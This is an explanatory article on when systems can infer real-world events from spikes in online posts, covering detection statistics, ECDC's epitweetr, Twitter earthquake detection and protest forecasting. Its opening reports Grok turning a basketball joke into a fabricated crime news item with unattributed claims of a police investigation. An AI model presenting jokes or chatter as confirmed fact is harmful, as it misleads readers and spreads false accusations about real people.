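# When should an AI system infer real-world events from spikes in online chatter?

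## What does it mean to infer an event from online chatter?

Inferring an event from online chatter means concluding that something has happened because a large number of public posts, searches and articles are about it. Epidemiologists have monitored chatter for signs of outbreaks since the 1990s, and around 2010 computer scientists began building programs to detect earthquakes and other sudden events from Twitter posts. More recently, companies have used language models to read the posts and write up the findings. Inference is difficult for all of these systems because people also post about things that have not happened, sometimes in very large numbers.

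On 16 April 2024 Klay Thompson, a guard for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, missed all ten of his shots in a loss to the Sacramento Kings that ended his team's playoff hopes. A shot that hits the rim and stays out is called a "brick" in basketball slang. That night Grok, the AI chatbot on the social platform X (formerly Twitter), generated a news item falsely claiming that Thompson had vandalised houses in Sacramento with bricks. Engadget's *X's AI bot is so dumb…* reproduces the text, which reads like a crime report. It says that windows were shattered, the authorities were investigating, the community was shaken, no one was injured, and Thompson had not yet made a statement. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025) lists the item as number five on X's trending list.

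There had been many posts, though. Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab…* (2024) traces the item to a copypasta, a block of text that users copy and post as their own. The writer claims to be a victim who is unhurt, but whose house was hit by bricks and is missing a window. The sheriff came quickly, and when the police asked who did it, the writer named Klay Thompson. Satire accounts were also "reporting" the vandalism, according to Sportskeeda (2024).

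*Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (The Decoder, 2024) counts the broken windows and the police investigation among the details that Grok made up. That seems slightly unfair, since the copypasta mentioned a missing window and police asking questions. "No injuries" may come from the writer's opening assurance. Many copies of one first-person story would also look like "several individuals" reporting damage if each copy were counted as a witness. The joke didn't mention Thompson's silence or an unclear motive, but those are stock phrases in crime reporting. So Grok's item matched the posts fairly closely, but it treated a joke as a report of real events.

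### The chain from event to claim

Several steps lie between an event and a system's claim about it. Something happens, people notice, some of them post, the platform spreads the posts, and the system counts or reads them and produces a conclusion. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004), written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a similar chain for disease. It runs from exposure to symptoms, then to behaviour (buying medicine, calling in sick), to the capture and processing of data, to an automated alert, and finally to an investigation by people who decide whether an outbreak exists. The chain was meant to measure delay, because every step takes time. Steps also lose information; for example, only some of the people who feel ill do anything that leaves a record.

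How much gets lost depends heavily on the event. *ASSED* (2019), a paper on detecting disasters through social media, reports that an earthquake or a hurricane usually draws tens to hundreds of thousands of tweets, while the landslides in its data drew five to ten at most. A landslide can bury a road and draw almost no chatter, so a lack of chatter is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

Reposting changes what the posts are evidence of. *Concurrent Bursty Behavior of Social Sensors in Sporting Events* (2014), a study that treats Twitter users as sensors, distinguishes original tweets, which have more to do with what users want to say about the world, from retweets, which have more to do with what they have come across online. A thousand posts about an earthquake could come from a thousand people who each felt the ground shake, or from one person who felt it and 999 who passed the post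 on. In the second case, only one post is an observation of the ground, and the other 999 are evidence of what people saw on the platform.

In the Thompson case, the chain started normally. An event occurred (the ten misses), a large audience saw it, and people posted about it. The chain broke at the posting step, where fans described the event in words that, read literally, describe a different event. Copying then removed the context, because the copypasta never mentions basketball. The reading step failed when Grok took the words literally, and the last step failed when the output appeared as news. Under the item, X had printed a warning that Grok could make mistakes and that readers should verify its output, and Engadget found fans jokingly "verifying" the vandalism in reply. Others posted corrections, but Know Your Meme noted at the time that the false item stayed up. Jokes, mock confirmations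 and corrections all increase the volume of posts about Thompson and bricks, so a system's own false claim can add to the chatter it monitors.

This chain runs from events to posts, but a system has only the posts and must work back to their cause. If a famous athlete had thrown bricks through windows in Sacramento, people would certainly have posted about it, but many other causes lead to much the same posts. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the chatter is if the event happened than if it did not, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then combines this ratio with how common such events are. Posts about Thompson and bricks were very probable after a game like that one, with or without any vandalism, so they were poor evidence of vandalism, however many there were.

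Sports posts can be enough to infer an event when they have few possible causes. *Human as Real-Time Sensors of Social and Physical Events* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2011) describes a service that monitored Twitter during American football games in the 2010–2011 season. It recognised events in the games within 40 seconds, with accuracy of up to 90%. The games were on a published schedule and only a limited number of things can happen in one, so a burst of posts about a touchdown during a game probably means there was a touchdown. Grok's summaries, by contrast, could be about anything, and slang from one subject could be mistaken for facts about another.

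### Three statements a system can make

A system that has noticed the Thompson posts could say any of the following:

- "People are posting about Klay Thompson vandalising houses."
- "Klay Thompson may have vandalised houses."
- "Klay Thompson vandalised houses."

Only the last claim is fully an event claim, a statement that something has happened in the world. The evidence for the first claim is far stronger because the system has the posts themselves and can count them and show them to anyone who doubts the count. A program may still sort posts under the wrong topic or receive only a sample, but rechecking the same data will usually reveal such mistakes.

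Further analysis of the same data cannot settle the last statement. It depends on five conditions: the writers meant what they wrote, they saw what they described or heard of it from someone who had, they identified it correctly, their posts are about this time and place, and the system read the posts properly. If each condition has a 90% probability of holding and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real conditions are not independent, and in the Thompson case a single joke broke several at once, so the number is only a rough illustration of how quickly confidence falls when an inference depends on several conditions, even if each seems likely to hold. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for research with online data, also identifies possible errors at every step of such a study, and treats generalizing from a platform's users to the world beyond them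 as a particular challenge.

A higher volume of posts supports one of the two statements much more than the other. Another ten thousand copies of the copypasta would have made it still more certain that people were posting about Thompson and bricks, but would have provided no new information about windows in Sacramento.

The middle statement, that something may have happened, conveys little unless it comes with a probability or somebody checks it, because almost anything may have happened. Public health procedures are built around checking. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system…*, a study of pastoralist communities in Ethiopia's Doolo zone, sets out definitions that Médecins Sans Frontières adapted from the World Health Organization (WHO). A signal is an unverified report or rumour of a possible acute risk to health. Once verified, it becomes an event. An alert is an event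 that has also been through a risk assessment and needs a response. Software engineers instead use "alert" for an automatic notice that a threshold has been crossed, sent before any person has looked. From here on, "alert" has the engineers' meaning, and "signal" means an alert or report that someone has judged worth checking.

According to WHO's *Surveillance in emergencies*, the organization's Western Pacific office uses AI to scan about 10,000 pieces of information a week, or roughly half a million a year. In 2025 its scanning systems identified close to 2,000 signals, and the office managed 81 new events. That is about one event for every 25 signals and one for every 6,400 items scanned. These ratios are loose, since some of the events may have reached the office by other routes, but a system that reported every signal as an event would have been wrong most of the time.

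In May 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, explained the Grok feature to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for Big Technology's *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*. Grok would work from posts alone, sometimes tens of thousands of them for one story, and would not look at the text of news articles. "It's summarizing what people say on X," Musk said. By that description, Grok's output should be the first of the three kinds of statement, and the Thompson item does open by saying that he "has been accused". But a serious accusation is itself an event, and nobody had made one. The next sentence states, without attributing the claim to anyone, that "authorities are investigating". Readers could not tell that both sentences were based on jokes.

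### Right and wrong alerts

Whether or not a system puts its conclusion into words, any given day ends in one of four ways. The event happens and the system raises an alert (a true alert), or there is an alert and no event (a false alarm). The event happens and no alert comes in time (a miss), or nothing happens and no alert comes (a correct silence). Take an invented system that watches a city's posts for large fires, at most one fire and one alert a day, over a year:

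| | Large fire | No large fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True alert: 30 days | False alarm: 20 days |
| **No alert in time** | Miss: 10 days | Correct silence: 305 days |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real events that the system detects. It caught 30 of the 40 fires, so its sensitivity is 75%. Positive predictive value, which they call precision, is the share of alerts that correspond to real events, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The share of days on which the system was right is a misleading measure because most days have no fire. The system scores 92% on it, but a system that never raised an alert would score 89%.

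Raising sensitivity often lowers positive predictive value, and vice versa. If the operators lower the threshold and catch five more fires but also get 40 more false alarms, sensitivity rises to 88% and positive predictive value falls to 37%. Buehler and colleagues describe this trade-off for outbreak detection and add that a better algorithm or a new type of data can improve one measure without worsening the other.

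False alarms tend to get noticed, as X found out, but misses don't, so counting them requires a good independent record of what happened, such as the fire brigade's log. The count also depends on how an event is defined. In *Beyond Trending Topics*, Becker, Naaman and Gravano (2011) wanted to separate real events on Twitter from popular hashtag games such as #thingsparentssay, which also produce surges of messages. They defined an event as a real-world occurrence with a period of time and a stream of messages "of substantial volume" about it. That definition suits a tool for browsing Twitter discussions, but it would be a bad one for a warning system, because a landslide with five tweets would not count as an event and so could never count as a miss.

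Lead time is how long the system's alert comes before official or press confirmation. If the alert comes at 14:05 and the fire brigade confirms the fire at 14:45, the lead time is 40 minutes. With diseases it can be much longer. The EIOS Newsletter, which covers a WHO-supported system for monitoring public sources, reports that South Korea's disease control agency screened nearly 100,000 media articles between June and October 2023 and detected 425 events. The agency detected eight of these, fewer than 2%, an average of 20 days before the official postings.

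Evaluators also assess speed more often than correctness. *A Review of Evaluations of Electronic Event-Based Biosurveillance Systems* (Gajewski, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) covers 20 published evaluations of 11 systems that search the internet for outbreaks. Evaluators had assessed timeliness for ten of the systems and validity for four.

The last measure, calibration, applies to systems that attach probabilities to their claims. It measures how closely those probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If the fire system assigns a 70% probability to a fire on 20 occasions, about 14 of them should prove to be fires. If only eight do, the system is overconfident, and its users should treat its 70% as closer to 40%.

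### Counters, screening teams and language models

The systems that make these inferences fall roughly into three types, though real systems often combine them. The first type, counters, compare the number of posts on a topic with a baseline, the number expected when nothing unusual is happening. They raise an alert when there is a spike, a rise larger than chance variation would usually produce. On its own, a counter shows only that people are posting more than expected, so the person who set it up or the person who receives the alert has to infer the cause.

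In event-based surveillance, teams use software to search news, social media and informal reports for outbreaks, and people then check the results. The share of work left to people varies a good deal. According to the review by Gajewski and colleagues, experts at ProMED (founded in 1994) screen reports by hand; the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (1997) translates and sorts news automatically, but an analyst decides whether to issue an alert; and HealthMap (2006) processes and maps reports automatically. WHO reports that its own system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, handles hundreds of thousands of articles a day for its analysts. *Early warning alert and response in emergencies* (2024), an operational guide for health workers, recommends automated outbreak detection but warns against relying on it too heavily, and advises having people with epidemiological expertise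 interpret the results in context.

Language-model agents read the posts and write the claim themselves. Grok is one example, and the Columbia Journalism Review still described it in 2025 as a chatbot set apart by its direct access to X users' posts. The Thompson item was one of several such errors that month. Models have become much stronger since, and a current one would probably recognize the joke. It would still have to infer what caused the posts, including jokes and deliberate hoaxes written by people it has never encountered.

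A counter tracking the words "Thompson" and "bricks" would also have sent an alert that night. The alert would have contained only those two words and a number, and anyone who looked into it would have found a basketball game. Grok instead described a suspect, a crime scene and a police investigation, which gave readers little reason to check. A monitoring agent, an AI system that continuously reads such posts and decides by itself when to report or act, could also call the sheriff.

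## How does a system tell that talk has spiked?

A counter needs a baseline and a threshold to raise alerts. Take a topic that averages 20 posts an hour. If people post independently and at a steady average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore √20, or about 4.5. A common rule sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. Here that is 33.4, so the counter sends an alert at 34 posts.

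The count has about a 0.27% chance of reaching 34 in an ordinary hour. For one topic, that means a false alarm about every 15 days, which most people could tolerate. A system that watches 10,000 such topics will produce about 27 false alarms an hour, or roughly 650 a day.

But people don't post independently. They reply to and copy one another, so posts arrive in clumps and the count varies more than it would under a Poisson distribution. Suppose the mean stays at 20 but the variance rises to 100. The standard deviation is now 10, and 34 posts is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The exact probabilities depend on the shape of the distribution, and the table uses the negative binomial, a common choice for clumped counts.

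| Variance | Threshold | Chance of reaching it in an ordinary hour | False alarms an hour across 10,000 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Poisson) | 34 | 0.27% | 27 |
| 100 | 34 | 9.9% | 990 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 58 | 0.28% | 28 |

A threshold of 50, three of the new standard deviations above the mean, still produces about 100 false alarms an hour because clumped counts have a long upper tail. Restoring the original false alarm rate requires a threshold of 58, nearly three times the normal volume, which makes the system much less sensitive. If an event doubles the posts to 40 an hour, the Poisson counter with its threshold of 34 will catch it in the first hour about 85% of the time. With clumped posts and a threshold of 58, the system will catch it about 11% of the time, assuming that the variance doubles too.

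### Estimating the baseline

Operators don't know the true mean and variance, so they estimate them from past counts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a set of rules called the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which needs only a few days of history. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes its three versions. C1 takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alert if today's count is more than three standard deviations above that mean. C2 does the same but skips the two days before today and uses the seven before those, so that an outbreak that began yesterday doesn't raise today's threshold.

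C3 adds up smaller excesses over the last three days. For each day, it takes the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeded the C2 baseline, subtracts one, and treats any negative result as zero. It raises an alert if the three results sum to more than 2. If the count is 1.8 standard deviations above the baseline three days in a row, the results are 0.8 each, or 2.4 in total, so C3 raises an alert when C1 and C2 would not. The CDC named C1, C2 and C3 "mild", "medium" and "ultra" for their increasing sensitivity.

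Seven days is very little data for estimating a standard deviation. If the mean and spread were known exactly and the counts followed a normal distribution, a count would exceed the three-standard-deviation line by chance on 0.13% of days, or about once in two years. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that estimating both from seven values raises this to 1.55%, or about once every 65 days. Small counts raise the false alarm probability further, to 9.5% in their example where the seven baseline values are all ones and twos.

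The remedy is to widen the limit to allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, does this in its current tool for counting social media posts. According to the manual, ECDC's *episomer*, the threshold is

U = ȳ + t × s × √(1 + 1/7)

where ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the past seven days, and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. For a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the threshold is then about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.96 if one ignores the uncertainty.

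A short baseline can also make a system miss an event that closely follows another. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, ran C1 on German reports of a type of salmonella in 2011. The rule detected a known outbreak from contaminated sprouts, but the cases from that outbreak then entered the baseline and raised the threshold so much that the rule would have missed a smaller outbreak just afterwards. ECDC's tool reduces this problem by giving less weight to past days that look like outliers. Its operators can also compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks, since people may post more on Mondays, say, than on Sundays.

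Paddy Farrington and colleagues took a longer view in a method they published in 1996. They wanted to screen the weekly reports reaching the UK's Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre, and *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* explains that they allowed for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution would. For a week in mid-November, the method works roughly like this:

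1. Collect the counts for the same week, and a few weeks on either side of it, in each of the past several years. Five years with three weeks on either side gives 35 counts.
2. Fit a regression in which the logarithm of the expected count follows a straight line over time, so that a disease that is slowly becoming more common gets a rising baseline. The variance is φ times the mean, with φ estimated from the data. (In the clumped example above, φ would be 5.)
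3. Reduce the weight of past weeks that look like outbreaks, and fit the regression again.
4. Extend the line to the current week, and set a threshold that the count should exceed only rarely if nothing unusual is going on.

The system then computes a single score by dividing the excess over the expected count by the gap between the expected count and the threshold. With an expected count of 20, a threshold of 34 and an actual count of 41, the score is 21/14, or 1.5, and any score of 1 or more triggers an alert. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives 0.5% as the usual false alarm rate and notes that the system ranks the flagged diseases by score so that investigators can start with the highest.

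A later revision uses data from the whole year, with a seasonal adjustment, but leaves out the most recent 26 weeks in case an outbreak is already under way. The UK Health Security Agency runs this version, according to *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*. Salmon and colleagues say the method is popular because it doesn't need tuning for each disease.

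Farrington's method therefore copes with winter flu and gradual growth, which C1 can wrongly flag as outbreaks or absorb into its baseline. But it needs several years of comparable data. Those data exist for a disease like salmonella but not for a phrase that people began posting last month, and a platform's users and rules can change a lot in five years. Health records are sometimes too disrupted to use this way as well. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, a 2025 study of Brazil, used C1 and C2 partly because the COVID-19 pandemic had destabilised the longer series.

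### Slow rises and bursts

C1, C2 and Farrington's method all judge one day or week at a time, so a rise that stays just under the threshold can continue for weeks without an alert. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which came into disease surveillance from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses over time. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the recursion:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

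Here yₜ is the latest count and k is a reference value somewhat above the mean. Each count above k adds to the sum and each count below k reduces it, but never below zero, so a long quiet spell can't offset a later rise. The system raises an alert when the sum exceeds a limit, h.

The standard choice of k, the amount subtracted from each hour's count before it is added to the running sum, depends on the size of the rise the system should catch. For a rise from 20 to 25 posts an hour, k is (25 − 20)/ln(25/20), or about 22.4. Suppose the alert threshold h is 20 and the next six hours bring 26, 24, 27, 25, 28 and 25 posts. Starting from zero, the sum goes 3.6, 5.2, 9.8, 12.4, 18.0, 20.6, so the system raises an alert in the sixth hour. A rule that alerts only when a single hour reaches 34 posts would have missed this rise.

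Statisticians compare such rules by their average run length, the average time until an alert. It should be long when nothing has changed and short once something has. For a simple threshold, it is 1 divided by the probability that the count crosses the threshold in any one hour. The threshold of 34 gives a false alarm about every 370 hours, and after a lasting rise to 25 posts an hour it takes about 20 hours to raise an alert. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM above gives a false alarm every 500 hours and detects the same rise in about eight hours.

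A CUSUM does worse on a brief jump. One hour with 36 posts would cross the threshold of 34 but add only 13.6 to the sum. A CUSUM is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the operators think the topic's normal rate is 20 posts an hour but it is really 23, the sum will drift upwards by 0.6 an hour until it produces an alert. This kind of error is easy to make on a growing platform.

In 2002, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg designed a burst model for streams such as email, where the times of individual messages are available. It uses the gaps between messages instead of counts per hour. The simplest version has two states, an ordinary state with long gaps on average (three minutes, for 20 posts an hour) and a burst state with shorter ones. The program looks for the sequence of states that best fits the observed gaps, with a penalty each time the stream enters the burst state. A few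 quick posts don't improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, but a sustained run does. The full model has many levels, each with shorter average gaps than the one below, so it can find an intense burst inside a longer, milder one.

This gives a start, an end and an intensity for each burst, and a short lull doesn't split one episode into several alerts. The model is very useful for working out afterwards when a topic took off. It is harder to use for live warnings, because later posts can change whether the last few minutes count as a burst. The basic version also compares the stream with its overall average, so it can classify an ordinary busy evening as a burst.

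### Many topics and many places

A system can reduce the 27 false alarms an hour by lowering the false alarm rate for each topic. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable probability of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 10,000 topics below 5% each hour, the system sets each topic's false alarm probability to 0.05/10,000, or 0.0005%. In the Poisson example, this raises the threshold from 34 to 44 and cuts false alarms from 27 an hour to about one every 41 hours. But it also cuts the chance of catching an event that doubles the posts in its first hour from 85% to 28%.

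A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alerts that are false alarms. It catches more real spikes than Bonferroni when many topics spike at once, but on a quiet day it is nearly as strict. Counting over longer periods also helps the system catch real spikes, but it delays every alert.

Operators can also choose which tests to correct for. For country alerts, ECDC's tool divides the false alarm rate by the number of countries, but its manual doesn't describe dividing it by the number of topics. Users can instead set a separate rate for each topic, for example to accept more false alarms for Ebola than for a milder disease.

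Dividing the data by place creates even more tests, since an outbreak could cover any group of neighbouring districts over any recent period. Martin Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic tries all of these combinations of districts and period, often many thousands. For each one, it compares the counts inside and outside with those expected from the populations, and it keeps only the combination that stands out most. The program then simulates, say, 999 data sets with no outbreak, finds the most extreme combination in each, and ranks the real one against them. Because the simulated data went through the same search, the comparison accounts for the number of combinations tried.

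Allévius and Höhle applied this scan to meningococcal disease in Germany's 413 districts in 2004 and 2005. It found a cluster around Aachen that matches a confirmed one. A different method, applied to totals for the 16 states, had found nothing, since an increase in a few districts is too small to show in a state's total. The scan also exceeded its threshold for much of the two years, which they think is probably because more districts had no cases than a Poisson model predicts.

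Kulldorff's version can miss an increase that happens everywhere at once, because the counts inside any area then look normal compared with the rest. It tends to search compact areas, so it may do badly on an outbreak that follows a river. It also requires the location of each case, which is a serious difficulty with posts.

### Epitweetr

In October 2020, ECDC published epitweetr, a free tool for detecting health threats on Twitter. *Epitweetr* (Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the tool that autumn. The tool searched Twitter for 70 topics, mostly infectious diseases, and tried to work out from the text which place each tweet was about. It then counted tweets by topic and place, leaving out retweets and quoted tweets, and applied a modified EARS with a seven-day baseline that gave less weight to past outliers. When a count crossed its threshold, the tool emailed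 an alert with the topic, the place, the number of tweets, the most frequent words and the share of tweets from trusted users.

The study covers alerts sent on working days from 19 October to 30 November 2020. Epidemic intelligence experts first read the information in the emails. If it suggested a threat that met ECDC's criteria, they treated the alert as a signal and looked for what had triggered it. A signal became an event if the information proved reliable and an official source had issued or confirmed it. Of the 11,313 alerts (about 365 per working day), 448 became signals, and 334 of those became events.

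Espinosa and colleagues calculate the positive predictive value in two ways. The "general" value, 3.0%, is the number of events divided by the number of alerts. The "specific" value, 74.6%, is the number of events divided by the number of signals. Both are correct, but the specific value measures the tool together with the people who threw out 96% of its alerts. The general value is accurate only if none of the 10,865 discarded alerts was about a real threat. Nobody investigated them, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

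A similar choice arises with alerts based on patients. Yemen's early warning system applies thresholds to case reports from health facilities. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* (Dureab, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports that staff verified 1,561 of the system's 2,075 alerts in 2013 as true (75%). Only six of the 2,075 (0.3%) were confirmed outbreaks, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know about outbreaks.

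For comparison, ECDC's experts also monitored Twitter by hand. Of their 273 signals, 269 were events, a far better rate than epitweetr's. But epitweetr found 334 (74%) of the 454 events that either method detected, while the experts found 269 (59%). The study gives sensitivities of 78.6% for epitweetr and 47.9% for the experts, but these are shares of all signals, including false ones. Neither pair of figures measures the share of all real events that each method caught, because there was no independent list of events to check against.

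The totals also contain duplicates. One hantavirus case could count separately for Argentina, South America and America. Both methods detected 149 of the events, but only 16 remained after the experts removed duplicates. For those 16, the experts validated epitweetr's version a median of 48.6 hours earlier than the other method's. A two-day lead is valuable, but the sample is small, and ten of the 16 events were about COVID-19.

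Part of the trouble was that epitweetr identified the right country for only 30% of a sample of 1,200 tweets. It mistook the word "real" for Ciudad Real in Spain and failed to connect tweets about the US president with the United States. Tweets assigned to the wrong country can cause a spike there and hide one in the right country. People were also tweeting so much about COVID-19 that the general search terms couldn't pick out particular developments, and the experts found more COVID-19 events by hand.

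Forty-nine of the signals consisted of a single tweet, which can happen when the baseline is close to zero. About half of these, 24, were events, compared with 78% of the larger signals. An earlier study of news reports, *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events*, removed days with only one report before applying its thresholds. The same filter here would have removed 25 false signals but also 24 events. An experienced reader can judge one informative tweet by its content, and the count adds very little.

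### Losing access to Twitter

ECDC has since retired epitweetr. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to the interface programs use to collect tweets. In 2026 ECDC launched a successor, episomer, which applies much the same method to posts from Bluesky, a smaller platform whose data is free. A seven-day baseline makes such a move easier because the tool can start again after a week, whereas a Farrington baseline would need years of data. The 2020 results don't carry over to Bluesky. Its users are different and fewer, so the share of alerts that are true and the share of events missed could both be quite different.

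Researchers' access to X's data may improve. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the fine to failures to give researchers data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these failures. X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from scraping it, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make these changes, and an independent audit will follow.

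It isn't clear that a health agency's daily monitoring would qualify. The data could also arrive too late. Bekavac and Palmieri found that the research interfaces of Meta and TikTok can take up to four days to add new posts. If X's were as slow, the delay would cancel epitweetr's two-day lead.

Better access would make the counts more complete, but a threshold would still show only that a count is unusual, not why. Even counts of laboratory-confirmed infections have this limitation. Reported cases of campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, rose in Germany in 2011 during an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Salmon and colleagues attribute the rise to greater awareness and more testing for gut infections, and suspect that campylobacter was no more common than usual. The German system recorded positive results but not the number of tests done, so no threshold applied to its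 counts could have distinguished more testing from more infections.

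## Where has early detection from online talk worked?

Earthquakes are among the easiest events to infer from a spike, because few other things produce a similar spike. People in the area feel the shaking at about the same time. Many of them react online within seconds, without needing to hear about the earthquake from one another.

### Earthquakes

Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, describe a detector that they built at the US Geological Survey (USGS) and that used nothing but tweets. It collected tweets containing "earthquake" or an equivalent such as "terremoto" or "gempa". The researchers wanted only people who had felt the shaking, so they discarded retweets, replies and anything with a link, whose writers had probably read about the earthquake somewhere. The detector then computed a ratio that seismologists also use to spot the arrival of a seismic wave:

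C = S / (m × L + b)

S is the average number of tweets a minute over the last minute, and L is the average over the hour before that. The constants m and b control the sensitivity, and the detector raises an alert when C exceeds 1. At the moderate setting (m = 4, b = 10), more than 10 tweets a minute triggers an alert after an hour with no earthquake tweets. If people averaged five earthquake tweets a minute during that hour, it takes more than 30.

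The researchers checked each alert against seismic catalogues:

| Setting | Confirmed earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Moderate | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Conservative | 18 | 1 | 0 |

At the moderate setting, 48 of the 53 alerts (91%) matched a known earthquake. Three others were classed as "possible" because they had the right kind of tweets but no catalogue entry. Some of these may have been real, since catalogues miss earthquakes in places with few instruments. The sensitive setting would have added 13 confirmed earthquakes and 73 false alarms.

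Both false alarms at the moderate setting came from California. An earthquake drill caused one, and the sonic boom of a landing space shuttle caused the other. Many people tweeted that the boom was *not* an earthquake, but the detector still counted the word "earthquake" in their tweets.

The USGS catalogue lists 5,175 earthquakes for the same period, so the detector found fewer than 1% of them. Most of the rest were too weak to feel or too far from people, so no detector that relies on online talk could have found them. The share of felt earthquakes it found would be a fairer measure, but there was no complete list of those. People reported shaking from more than 48 earthquakes on a USGS website, so the detector missed some felt ones, but 11 of the 48 it found had no reports there.

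About 75% of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake. The USGS took between two and 20 minutes to publish a location and magnitude from seismic data, depending on how many instruments were nearby.

Earle and colleagues point out that they chose m and b using the same data on which they counted the false alarms (five months according to their abstract, although the dates they give, August to November 2009, cover four). The detector would therefore probably raise more than two false alarms over a similar period of new data. But it later ran live for years. *Tweet Earthquake Dispatch*, a case study of the operational version, reports that it found two or three earthquakes a day, including some that the agency's automatic seismic processing had missed.

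The detector could also distinguish, to some extent, between tweets from witnesses and tweets from people reading the news. After two earthquakes in Indonesia, tweets from the affected area shot up and the detector raised alerts within two minutes. After one near Samoa, no immediate tweets came from Samoan communities, and the detector raised no alert as tweets gradually increased with the spread of the news elsewhere. Earle and colleagues wanted this, because an alert about something already in the news is useless to a seismologist, but for people in Samoa the detector had still missed an earthquake.

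The non-profit European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) now runs a broader version. It monitors tweets, visits to its earthquake website and launches of its LastQuake app, because people who have just felt shaking want to know what it was. Bondár, Steed and colleagues (2020) explain in *Accurate Locations of Felt Earthquakes Using Crowdsource Detections* that the tweet counter covers 59 languages and accepts only tweets of fewer than seven words, since frightened people write briefly. The centre collects the data on visits and app launches itself, so no platform can cut off its access to them.

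EMSC combines crowd detections with seismic data. Robert Steed and colleagues tested this method on earthquakes from 2016 and 2017. According to MIT Technology Review's *Crowdsourced reports could save lives when the next earthquake hits* (2019), the crowd detections were 85% accurate alone and 97% accurate with seismic data. The combined method located about half of the earthquakes in under two minutes, a minute faster than the seismic network alone.

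A surge in online activity can give a program the time and rough location of a possible earthquake. The program searches the records of seismic stations within about 1,000 km for waves that would fit an earthquake there. It calculates a location from those waves, then searches again around the new location. For an earthquake in central Italy in August 2016, the first estimate, from website traffic, was about 450 km off, but one round of corrections brought it very close to the final location.

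The program publishes a location only if the waves fit well and the stations surround the earthquake well enough. Bondár and colleagues tested these rules on data from late 2019 that they had not used to set them, and 153 of 288 candidates passed. For each type of trigger, 95% of the published locations were within about 50 km of the centre's standard ones. Rejecting nearly half of the candidates is a serious drawback, but the researchers judged that the public dislikes false alarms much more than imprecise locations.

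The centre still works this way. Bossu, Landès and colleagues, in *Real-time monitoring of global seismicity*, report that crowd detections typically come 10 to 90 seconds after an earthquake, usually before any seismic detection. They also warn that explosions, sonic booms and meteorites can shake windows and produce the same reports. In June 2024 people in Corsica, on Elba and along the Italian coast reported shaking from a meteorite. A surge therefore shows that people felt shaking, and EMSC's *The LastQuake system* concludes from it only that an earthquake has "probably occurred". Seismic data can then settle the question within minutes, but few other kinds of event can be checked so quickly.

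*Smartphone App Earthquake Detections* (Bossu, Steed and colleagues, 2019) found that the method also depends on having enough users near the epicentre. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, LastQuake detected the rush of users within 70 seconds, according to SCOR Foundation's *How was LastQuake used in the immediate aftermath*. Less than five minutes after the earthquake, it notified all its app users, and the notification caused another rush of visits. These visitors were responding to the alert, so they added no evidence of shaking.

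Instruments can be even faster. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* describes a different app, which detected the same earthquake in 12.1 seconds from the motion sensors of 20 phones, without anyone having to type. Online talk is most useful where sensors are sparse or their data arrive late.

### Protests

Unlike earthquakes, protests get talked about beforehand, because organisers have to announce a time and place to draw a crowd. EMBERS, a system built by a group of universities and companies with funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used such announcements to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries.

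*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that predicted protests by merging forecasts from five models. One looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" with a future date in the same sentence, and for Facebook pages announcing protests. Another counted protest-related words in tweets and news and combined the counts with data such as exchange rates. Two more used only tweets, and the last projected recent protests forward. EMBERS sent out about 40 forecasts a day, each with a date, a city, the type of people protesting, their reason and a probability.

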